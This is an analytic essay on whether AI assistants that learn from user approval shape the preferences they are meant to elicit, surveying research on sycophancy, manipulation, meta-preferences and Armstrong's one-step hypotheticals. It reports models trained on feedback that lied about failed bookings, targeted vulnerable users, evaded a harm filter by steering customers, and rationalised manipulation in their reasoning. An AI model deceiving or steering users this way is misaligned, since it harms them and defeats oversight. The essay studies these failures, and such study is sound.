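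Judging whether the system influenced Bob requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how his reward function would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy influences him if it makes some ways his reward function could develop more or less likely than they are under that baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences him.

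The difference between influence and an incentive for influence helps with Ruth's case. If she would never have formed a view of her delays on her own, any assistant that leads her to form one has influenced her, even if it has no stake. It has an incentive to influence her only if it would do its job less well by leaving her views to develop on their own. But the definition does not separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that other stories fit exactly the same numbers as Bob's, and that in some of them the influence seems welcome.

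### Why planning less far ahead may not help

Bob's example suggests that an easy remedy would be to stop the system from planning three steps ahead. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter planning horizons help. Some recommended them, others found incentives for influence even when a system plans only one step ahead, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the length of the horizon has several separate effects.

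A short horizon can prevent a system from learning some kinds of influence. If it takes ten conversations to talk Ruth out of her dislike of late starts, a system trained on single conversations cannot learn how to do it. A short horizon can also make influence not worthwhile, as with Bob, because the system takes the early loss and never reaches the later gains. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple case with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. They prove that influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough, if the person's average rating after the change would be higher than anything the system could achieve without it.

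But a short horizon can also leave out the downsides of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one optimized over a longer period will account for the later drop in engagement and avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

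An assistant that learns from user ratings can be rewarded for asking questions that make people feel better in the moment. On an evening when Ruth has done nothing, it might ask, "Don't you deserve a rest after the week you've had?" She agrees, feels better and gives it a good rating, but misses a deadline nine days later. If the system learns only from that evening's rating, it is rewarded for asking the question again. Training it over a longer horizon, so that later outcomes count too, might teach it not to. But it might also teach the system that a month of such questions will leave Ruth with standards that are easier to meet. Developers would have to know which kind of influence they were facing before they could choose a horizon. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found none that avoided both unwanted influence and excessive caution.

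### Models trained on approval

These models describe incentives that a real system might not respond to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, hold repeated rounds of conversation with users played by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in users who wanted that encouragement and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

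One tactic the model learned was to ask steering questions. When the booking tool failed, users tended to rate the model lower if it admitted the failure. The model sometimes cast doubt on the trip instead, with remarks like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the customer no longer wants the ticket, the model has no failure to admit. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Whether to travel is a first-order preference, but an assistant could use the same tactic on Ruth's view of her habits.

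In another test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no change. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the test scores. By analogy, an assistant might steer only the people who have no firm view of their own habits, and an average over all its users would not reveal this.

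Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they admit that some were unrealistic. They also trained mostly on conversations of one or two steps, because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the kind of slow influence that succeeds in Bob's example.

A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the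 users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits the clickbait pattern. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

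In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The messages became more persuasive, but harmful behavior also became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior they checked. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or by 188.6%. In the other model's posts, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the posts also became more popular, so training on approval doesn't always make a model less honest. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, which suggests that the gain in appeal was not limited to the simulated audience.

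### How a slight preference grows in training

No model has to plan for this to happen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. In an idealized version, the probability of a reply *y* after training is proportional to

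P_before(y) × e^(β × r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the training. Replies with some feature become more common if they tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than replies without it. With weak training, this simply means a higher average score.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with users' false beliefs, but the formula holds for any feature of a reply, including the choice of question. Suppose Ruth's assistant asks about late nights 5% of the time and about the manual otherwise, and that questions about late nights score one point higher because the conversations that follow go more smoothly. Training raises the share of questions about late nights to about 13% with β = 1, 51% with β = 3, and 89% with β = 5. If the assistant had never asked about late nights, this kind of training would have left that share at zero.

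Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts, but these questions had known answers, and raters who judge a conversation about Ruth's habits have no known answer to check against.

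Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer replies that repeat it. Ruth would be in that position whenever she rated her own assistant's replies.

Feedback training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers have found it in models before any such training, though another attempt did not find it in OpenAI's base models. The paper also cites a study in which 11 models took the user's side in a moral conflict in 48% of cases, whichever side that was. An assistant that sided with Ruth in this way would make her first answer harder to take back, even if she gave it only because of how the question was worded.

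A sycophantic assistant adopts Ruth's view, whereas an assistant that rigs her answer gets her to adopt a view that suits the assistant. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a gradual form of rigging called "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences after long interaction. The research on sycophancy shows that training on approval can distort what a model says to people. Apart from the booking assistant's doubts about the weather, these experiments offer little direct evidence that such training also teaches a model to choose questions for their effect. None of them measured people's judgments about their own desires.

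### Plans and chosen wordings

Evidence of deliberate planning is harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. With vulnerable users, the reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive them, and almost always presented this as being for their own good. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply, even when it resembles a plan. In this case, training had rewarded harmful replies that the model gave without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning may have been a justification for a habit it already had.

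Human researchers, on the other hand, have openly chosen questions for the answers they produce. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that a learning system has to assume some rule by which people compare two pieces of behavior. The researchers reworded the question so that people's answers would fit the assumed rule, instead of changing the rule to fit people. The system learned the goal of the task more accurately when the new wording directed people to how much each piece of behavior had improved the expected outcome. Results were mixed when the wording directed them to how far each piece fell short of the best possible decisions.

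These researchers weren't trying to mislead anyone, and one of their wordings did improve the result. They knew this because they could check what the system had learned against the task's known score, but there is no such score for Ruth's habits. If the assistant finds a wording that gets clear, consistent answers from her, those answers alone won't show whether the wording helped her say what she thought or shaped her answers.

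## Whether later approval can justify a change of values

If Ruth's answers cannot show whether the assistant shaped them, the assistant could wait a year and ask whether she is glad her view changed. People often apply this test to one another. A man who hated his piano lessons as a boy might thank his parents for them at thirty, and most people would take his thanks as a sign that the parents were right to insist. Ruth might likewise say in a year that she now starts her jobs early, is happier for it and wouldn't go back.

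### Whose approval counts

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of approval would be worth very little. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her until she routinely eats badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but we can suppose that the outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

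Alice's approval cannot show that the influence was acceptable, because the influence produced the approval. Any assistant that carries on until the person is content will win approval, whether it teaches or manipulates. Disapproval would be more informative, because Alice would resent the assistant despite its months of soothing her to win her over.

The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows how much depends on the choice of judge. Suppose the system shows him one at every step, and that doing nothing scores zero. These are the totals:

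| Who judges every step | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Bob as he is when each step happens | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 |

If Bob as he is at the end judges the outcome, an AI system can score better by changing his values, even within a single step, so a short planning horizon no longer protects him. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback resembles this arrangement. Raters compare replies after reading them, when a reply may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

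Letting a person's original values decide causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates the life. By his original values, the assistant should still encourage him to continue.

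So neither the person's original self nor their later self can safely judge the change. Perhaps the assistant should ask people what they think of being changed in a particular way. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly record this, because its reward functions score what happens to a person but not the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that scoring those changes too might help capture whether an influence is legitimate.

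### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that nobody can identify manipulation without knowing users' meta-preferences. A recommender system chooses which films, songs or posts to show people and learns from how they respond. When its predictions improve, it may have learned what its users like, its users may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

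Other researchers had tried to solve this by identifying what caused the change. One method serves users according to the preferences they would have had without the system. Another penalizes the system for shifting preferences in ways that random recommendations would not. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome a shift that the system caused. A causal analysis would treat two people alike if they came to love opera through the same series of recommendations, even if one was delighted and the other felt that the system controlled how he spent his evenings.

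Ashton and Franklin distinguish several attitudes that a single question to Ruth could easily mix together. A person can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure, but they may not want to lose it. A person can also want their preferences to change in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wants to start liking them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how their preferences change. Ruth might want to become an early starter through her own efforts, but object to becoming one through remarks that the assistant timed for her worst evenings.

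By this standard, Alice's assistant wronged her when it began to soothe her. She had asked for help in keeping a resolution and had never agreed to give it up. This verdict is better than one based on her later satisfaction, and it doesn't depend on fast food being bad for her. But it relies on her earlier view of how she should change. The Alice who now eats without guilt may think that people should let an assistant talk them out of their worries, and Ashton and Franklin do not explain why her earlier view should have more authority.

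They propose that a recommender should tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals and the user says this is wrong, the system would treat the pattern as an anomaly. Both ideas have weaknesses. The first requires a system that can predict its effect on someone's preferences, and a manipulator needs the same ability. The second relies on users to notice when the system has described them wrongly, but people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted about half of the false reports of their own views.

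Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could set out to change people's meta-preferences first, and would then have permission to change everything else. They do not know how easy this would be, though they believe that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. In their example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish. The comparison is not very reassuring in Alice's case, because her assistant eroded her wish to be healthy and, unlike a restaurant, could talk to her every day.

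### What makes a higher-order judgment one's own

Philosophers reached this difficulty decades before Ashton and Franklin did. Watson (1975) raised it in *Free Agency* against Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. Suppose Ruth wants to delay and also wants to start early. She wants her wish to start early to win, but she also wants to be a relaxed person whose wish to delay wins. Her second-order desires were supposed to settle the conflict between her first-order ones. Watson objects that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so adding them increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special standing. Ruth might not care which second-order desire prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton does not care which first-order desire does.

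Frankfurt had anticipated that someone might go on forming desires of ever higher orders. He answered that a person can make a decisive commitment to one desire, after which no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means refusing to continue. If the commitment is what matters, the levels of desire are unnecessary, because a person could commit to a course of action without first forming a desire about a desire.

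Watson distinguishes desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, define a good and defensible life. People usually ask first what is most worth doing, and their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. On this view, the assistant should ask Ruth what her free afternoons are worth to her, and pay less attention to how she feels about wanting them.

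That may be a better question, but the assistant could still steer the answer. Watson notes that a strong desire can colour people's judgment while it lasts, and that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that sound like values but that their own judgment doesn't support. Asking in a cool moment would remove the effect of a passing desire, but not the effect of months of calm conversation with an assistant. Watson also argues that people can reject some of their ends only from the standpoint of others they keep. When Ruth looks back after a year, she has to judge the change from her current outlook, and the more of that outlook the assistant has altered, the less basis she has for objecting.

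The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) states the general worry that manipulation or oppression may taint people's judgments about themselves as much as their everyday decisions. If a judgment at each level needs approval from the level above, the demand for approval never ends. *It's Easy Being Free* imagines a woman who acts on desires she does not want to act on. Enough therapy could bring those desires into line with her second-order volitions, but she could also end the conflict by changing her second-order volitions to fit the way she already acts. An assistant that developers score on how well Ruth's habits match her endorsements could exploit this by talking her into approving of her delays instead of helping her end them.

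Some philosophers therefore look at how a person came to hold a value. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, which requires values formed without coercion or manipulation. Ruth's assistant would find this hard to apply without an independent account of manipulation. If manipulation means changing people in ways they would not want to be changed, the assistant has to ask about her meta-preferences again.

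John Christman offers a more definite test. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its first condition, that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. Christman adds that nothing may have inhibited the reflection behind this lack of resistance, and that the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. By this test, Alice's new attitude to food is not autonomous if she would have resisted on noticing, in the second week, that the assistant was quieting her fears because this raised its score. This holds even though she is now content with the change.

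This improves on asking for approval of the result, since a person can like where they ended up and object to how they got there. But much depends on when Alice considers the process. In the second week she might resist, but by the tenth she may have relaxed enough to find the eleventh week's soothing harmless. She could come to accept each step this way, even though the whole process would have appalled her at the start. Christman could reply that the soothing inhibits reflection, which his further condition forbids. Someone would then have to decide which kinds of comfort inhibit reflection and which merely remove a needless fear.

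Applying the test also involves asking people about their values, which can change their answers. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that requiring self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflection can itself be disruptive. If the assistant showed Ruth a history of how her view of her delays developed, it would have to choose which conversations to include, and her reaction to that choice could become part of her view.

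In later work, Christman asks whether people feel alienated from a trait when they consider how they acquired it (examined in Quante 2012, *Autonomous by default*). This test requires less than active approval, so it suits the many habits that people never think about. It is also easier to pass for someone whom an assistant has taught to feel comfortable with the change. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides replies to the regress into structural ones, like Frankfurt's, and procedural ones, like Christman's, and argues that both run into difficulties.

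### Better off by one's own judgment

A similar dispute arose over nudges, which change how options are presented without forbidding any. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well for a driver who follows satellite navigation, because she already knew where she wanted to go. It works adequately for a smoker who keeps failing to quit, provided we go by his judgment when he resolves to quit rather than when he gives in and smokes.

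Sunstein has acknowledged that the standard gives no clear guidance when a nudge helps to form the preferences by which people later judge it. People may be content with whichever of two arrangements they got. For example, one set of conversations might leave Ruth happy with early starts a year later, while another might leave her happy with late ones. If so, both would make her better off as judged by herself. Carroll and colleagues cite a paper by Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul on this problem as part of an unresolved debate about what welfare means for people who change.

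When Ruth answers two wordings of a question differently, the assistant might ask which wording she would prefer to answer. The economist Douglas Bernheim has argued that such choices about choices are as open to framing as any others. The assistant would have to describe the two wordings, and Ruth's choice might depend on whether it called them "the blunt question and the kind one" or "the honest question and the soft one". If he is right, her preference is not a neutral way to decide between the wordings, though it isn't worthless. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted sensible rules for choosing far more often than silly ones, so their choices about choices were not arbitrary.

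Bernheim's own method, developed with Antonio Rangel, first sets aside choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. It then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. Ruth would probably never choose to deliver a translation late when she could deliver it on time, so the method can rank on-time delivery higher. If her answer about early and late starts changed with the wording, and she understood both versions, the method would leave the two starts unranked.

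In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that much of behavioural economics pictures a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. On this view, the economist's job is to strip away the errors and recover the preferences. Infante and colleagues found no psychological basis for the inner agent. Suppose a customer takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. He might do the same even with perfect information, attention and self-control, because cake could appeal to him more when he sees it first, and then the economist would have no error to correct.

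This matters for Armstrong's plan to let people say which of their habits are biases. If Ruth gives her dread more weight in conversations that begin with the medical manual, she has not necessarily made a mistake. Correcting every mistake in her reasoning could still leave her with two different answers, depending on how the conversation began.

Bernheim, whose work with Rangel was among their targets, has replied that his approach does not need an inner rational agent. He suspects that people combine the different aspects of their experience into an overall judgment only when something requires one, such as a choice or a question. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mind than about what an adviser may do. Bernheim would still rank options where a person's well-informed choices agree. Sugden would stop judging what is good for people and give them more opportunities to choose.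 Ruth's assistant could follow Sugden by offering her a calendar that she can override on any day, though it would still have to pick the default.

### Discovering values or putting them together

The idea of an inner rational agent belongs to a wider view that there is a fact about whether Ruth's delays are a mistake by her own standards, even if she doesn't know it. Good questions bring her answer closer to that fact, while bad questions and harmful steering move it further away. Her approval a year later is evidence about the fact, but it is unreliable if the assistant has influenced it. This view makes it easy to say that an elicitation went wrong. People can also use it to excuse a great deal, because someone sure of Ruth's real values might see a lie that led her to them as a favor.

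Stuart Armstrong rejects this picture. He wants an AI to synthesize a person's values from their many partial and conflicting preferences, and he does not claim that the synthesized values existed beforehand. One of his reasons is that theories that posit a unique answer offer no effective method for finding it, so he thinks it would be dangerous to design an AI as though it were discovering one.

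To carry out the synthesis, someone has to choose which features of Ruth's mind count as preferences, how much weight each gets, and how far her judgments about her own desires may alter those weights. Facts about Ruth can't settle these choices. In Armstrong's early proposal, the higher-level preference won every conflict. In his later work, a weak meta-preference can lose to a strong desire, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behavior need not override love for a particular person. The later approach seems wiser, but that is a judgment about what matters, and someone who valued self-discipline above everything else might disagree. Armstrong accepts that the method rests on a few arbitrary choices, but he hopes that different reasonable choices would all avoid disaster, even if their results differed in detail.

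People tend to reject a set of values simply because someone else has worked it out for them, so Armstrong suggests involving them in the process. He adds that if the synthesis is reasonably safe, designers might want the AI to manipulate people subtly towards accepting it. Ruth's approval would then show only that the manipulation had worked. She might also find out and stop trusting the assistant, which is a reason to let her amend the result herself, even if her first changes are capricious.

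In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also hold that people construct their preferences, drawing on reasons and values. They point out that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once that person's preferences change. The paper, which Ashton and Franklin co-wrote, moves away from their earlier emphasis on learning what each user wants. It proposes that a general-purpose assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate. Such standards could forbid an assistant to exploit Ruth's worst evenings, even if nobody had established her true view of her delays. People would still have to agree on what makes an assistant good, and a person's own meta-preferences might conflict with the agreed standard.

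If values are constructed, steering Ruth can mean that the assistant's choices settled something her own attitudes had left open, or overrode something they had settled. It cannot mean leading her away from an answer that already existed. Some ways of steering her are still worse than others. If the assistant misreports what she said, or tells her that clients complained when they did not, her new view is based on a falsehood. Armstrong's synthesis is meant to filter out preferences that depend on such factual errors. If the assistant talks her into careless translations, it goes against a commitment she has held throughout her career. And if it asks about April because shorter hours are easier for it to deliver, the reason for her answer has nothing to do with her.

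These objections assume that honesty, existing commitments and the questioner's motives matter, but not that there is a hidden true answer. Someone who constructs values has to defend those assumptions as values, and Armstrong allows for this by admitting to arbitrary choices. The case is harder when Ruth excuses her delays after hearing about the contract first and condemns them after hearing about the manual first. If both conversations were honest and neither served the assistant, someone who holds the construction view has no grounds for calling either answer wrong. They can still fault an assistant that asks in only one order and records the result as her settled opinion.

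## Short hypothetical questions as a safeguard

An assistant could ask Ruth about her delays in one order and then the other, but by the second round she would already have excused the contract delay or condemned the manual delay, which could affect her answers. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that the AI predict how she would react to each question if it were the first one she heard. Most of the questions are never asked, and the AI infers her preferences from all the predictions together.

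### Preferences that need a prompt

Armstrong observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. While writing the post, he was thinking about how to explain his idea, not about his politics, personal safety or taste in music, though he could have answered questions about all three. He borrows a comparison from Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, who points out that translators have much trained knowledge that they can't find by introspection and that comes to mind only when they see a sentence. Ruth could not list everything she knows about medical vocabulary, and she isn't thinking about her delays while she translates a leaflet.

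Armstrong locates preferences in the mental models that people use to think about a situation. What he calls a partial preference compares situations in one respect inside such a model and ignores everything else. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is an example. His definition has four parts:

- A mental model M contains properties that can take different values. Ruth's model of a large job might include when she starts, whether she dreads it and whether it arrives on time.
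- A set of states S fixes some of these properties and leaves the others open. "I start late and dread it" is one set, and it covers both punctual and late deliveries.
- A grounding function links each set of states to the possible worlds that fit it, so that the AI knows what Ruth's thought refers to.
- A judgment J compares two sets of states. J(S₁, S₂) is positive if she prefers the first, and its size is the strength of her preference. Swapping the two reverses the sign, so J(S₂, S₁) = −J(S₁, S₂).

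Ruth's judgment is higher-order if the model includes her own desires, as when she compares wanting to put off a job with not wanting to put it off. J doesn't have to cover every pair of sets, and most people leave most pairs uncompared. Armstrong admits that the strength of a preference is hard to define.

### The set of questions and the map

A hypothetical, in Armstrong's sense, is any short intervention that makes a person use a mental model and pass judgment within it. It could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person doesn't have to answer, only to think. If H is the set of short interventions that could happen at time *t*, there is a map

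f : H → {(M, J)}

from each intervention to the model and judgment it would trigger. The map covers every question somebody could have put to Ruth at that time, although at most one of them can actually reach her first.

Some moments are bad for thinking, so Armstrong extends the set to a period such as a week. The set then contains every short intervention that could happen during that week, provided it is the first. So Ruth's reaction to a question about the manual on Thursday is the one she would have if nobody had asked her about the contract on Tuesday. The aim is to stay close to what Armstrong calls an "unvarnished initial reaction", and to give the AI little power to change her values when it should be reporting them.

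Nobody could test a person on so many questions. Armstrong calls the map highly idealized and proposes that the AI estimate it from whatever it knows about the person. Ruth's assistant might ask her one question and predict her reactions to thousands more.

The questions may be about things the person has never considered. Armstrong mentions the trolley problem, and whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. He describes asking such questions as the first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal to give people what they would want if they knew more and thought better. One-step hypotheticals cover only what people, as they are now, would think when they first met a new problem.

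Armstrong separates simple reactions from composite ones. His example of a composite reaction is his answer to whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance that all of them will die. His answer took two paragraphs and drew on history, the firefighters' ages and the value of a life. He treats such an answer as a collection of partial preferences linked by reasoning. "Is leaving large jobs until late a mistake?" could easily prompt the same kind of reasoning in Ruth. The assistant would do better to imagine smaller questions, such as whether she would rather not have felt like putting off the manual that Monday.

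### Why one step leaves less room to steer

Suppose the assistant can choose from ten wordings each time it speaks. With one question, it has ten possible routes through the conversation. With five questions in a row, it has 10⁵, or 100,000, and it can choose each wording after hearing Ruth's last answer. If one route in a thousand leads her to the answer that suits the assistant, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of the ten routes does, whereas about 100 of the 100,000 probably would.

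Longer conversations also let influences build on one another. Ruth makes her second answer fit her first, gives reasons for both, and hears a summary that goes slightly beyond what she said. With a single question, she has no earlier answer to match and no summary to accept.

A fifty-word message can be written in far more than ten ways, so limiting the number of steps restricts the assistant only if something also limits the wording. Including every wording in the map is a better protection, because an assistant that must take account of every reaction has less to gain from finding the one wording that produces the convenient answer.

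A short message can also have a large effect. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks whether anything is wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with us. Most people would say no. But he points out that an AI might be able to rewrite a person's goals in that time, since people have fallen in love faster. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, short written messages had about two-thirds of the effect of whole conversations. Those messages were designed to persuade, so a plain question should do less. Still, a question should count as short only if it changes the person little, which designers can't establish by counting words or minutes.

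### Contradictory answers and who weighs them

The assistant might imagine asking Ruth whether she would like to be rid of her habit of putting things off. Each version mentions one job as an example, and she hears it in either the morning or the evening. The table shows invented average reactions, from −10 (she strongly wants to keep the habit) to +10 (she strongly wants to lose it).

| Time of the question | Mentions the contract | Mentions the manual |
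|---|---|---|
| Morning | −6 | +2 |
| Evening | −2 | +6 |

Armstrong expects contradictions like these. Different phrasings may trigger different models of the same issue, or different judgments within one model, and people may react differently to the same question at another time or when someone else asks it. He also expects more contradictions on new problems than on everyday ones. When a reader asked whether the hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, he answered that they do a bit of both. He thinks the answers still contain a lot of information, because the way they vary with the wording isn't random. The reader also worried that someone might give a random answer about Neanderthals and later find reasons for it. Armstrong replied that this wouldn't matter, since nobody would go through all the questions.

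The table shows that Ruth judges her delays about four points more harshly in the evening, and eight points more harshly when she thinks of the manual. But the assistant can't use it to decide what to do about the habit, because the four cells average zero and that average changes with how the assistant weights them. Counting the morning three times as heavily as the evening gives −1, and the reverse gives +1. Counting the manual three times as heavily as the contract gives +2.

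In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) works through a similar case in which someone prices a small violin. The imagined valuations vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and by whether the question describes the violin, accurately, as handmade. There are fewer evening valuations than morning or midday ones, so one could give each of them more weight, which raises the average slightly. One could also ask whether the morning, midday or evening self best represents the person, and whether their liking for handmade things is strong and genuine or just a passing warm feeling. Armstrong says the person's meta-preferences are highly relevant to these choices.

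Ruth's views about which of her judgments to trust are relevant, but the AI gets them from the same map as the judgments themselves. If it asks whether she trusts her evening judgments, she may say yes in the evening and no in the morning. The designers have to give those two answers weights before the AI can use them to weigh anything else. Armstrong's synthesis of a person's values also needs designers to set the first weights.

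If every wording counts equally, the average depends on which wordings they list. Suppose the list has 50 versions of the contract question and 50 of the manual question, spread evenly over the day, with the same reactions as in the table. The average is zero. Adding another 50 paraphrases of the manual question raises it to about +1.3, although Ruth's reactions haven't changed. Weighting each question by how likely someone is to ask it avoids this, but then what she values depends partly on her friends' habits of conversation.

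If the assistant could choose the weights, it could steer the result without speaking to Ruth. So the designers would have to fix the weights before they or the assistant knew which result each set would produce.

### Long theories that would convince

The answer to a one-step question can also involve many further steps. *Conditional meta-preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, points out that people's judgments about their own preferences are often conditional. Someone may want to accept a philosophical position if they meet a very convincing argument for it, or give up a cause if it leads to disasters. Someone else may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but drop it if most of their friends do.

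Ruth might sincerely answer the assistant's one short question by saying, "If a long theory about work convinced me, I'd want to live by it." But to serve that preference, the assistant must work out which long theories would convince her, and it can look through as many as it likes. It can then use any of the 100,000 routes again, with her permission.

Armstrong responds to this loophole in three ways. He would accept a conditional preference only if its condition could be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person. He would give the preference more weight if it fits a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be. He also suggests that the preference for convincing theories might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. If one book would persuade Ruth to prefer early starts and another would persuade her to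 prefer late ones, her wish to follow a convincing book gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

The third reply works only if the AI considers the books on both sides and finds them about equally convincing. If one side has better writers, the preference favors that side, whether or not its case is sounder. The first reply is safer, and it would still let Ruth's view depend on a list of nine translations that clients had returned with corrections, which she could read in a minute. But it would leave out what she would conclude from a careful book on how people work, even if she wanted such books to influence her.

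### Longer periods, strange cases and future tastes

Choosing the period involves a similar trade-off. If the assistant considers only Ruth's reactions on one Tuesday night, it may mistake a bad evening for a lasting preference. A week includes more of her moods, and a year includes both busy and quiet seasons. But Armstrong warns that a longer period leaves more room for drift and manipulation. Requiring each question to be the first in the period removes the effect of earlier questions, but not of the assistant's other actions. If it had closed her calendar at six since January, her imagined reactions in December would reflect months of living that way.

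Strange cases also cause trouble, because the questions may be about anything. The assistant could imagine asking Ruth whether she would give up her delays if one of them led to a mistake in a hospital manual that killed a patient. She would say yes as strongly as the scale allows, and that one reaction could outweigh several mild ones about ordinary jobs. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious. People's concepts may no longer apply in such situations, since a conscious plant might not be what anyone means by a plant. Armstrong says the method imposes the lower weight even if the person feels certain. This limits what one-step hypotheticals can contribute, because he values them partly for showing how people react to new problems, and his method gives the least weight to reactions to the newest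 ones.

People also make mistakes about their own future tastes. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong imagines someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but believes today that they will still want apples. A one-step question about tomorrow's fruit gets the wrong answer, however neutral the wording. He calls this a known problem with the method and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. In theory, assessing them at a single moment might still be enough if the person also has a meta-preference for following their tastes as they change. For Ruth, such a preference would favor a calendar she can change every week.

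When the future is more distant, the person's prediction and their eventual view can both mislead. *Models of preferences in distant situations* compares three statements about a person, X, who isn't poor:

- If X were poor, X would put consumption before saving.
- X says, "If I were poor, I would put saving before consumption."
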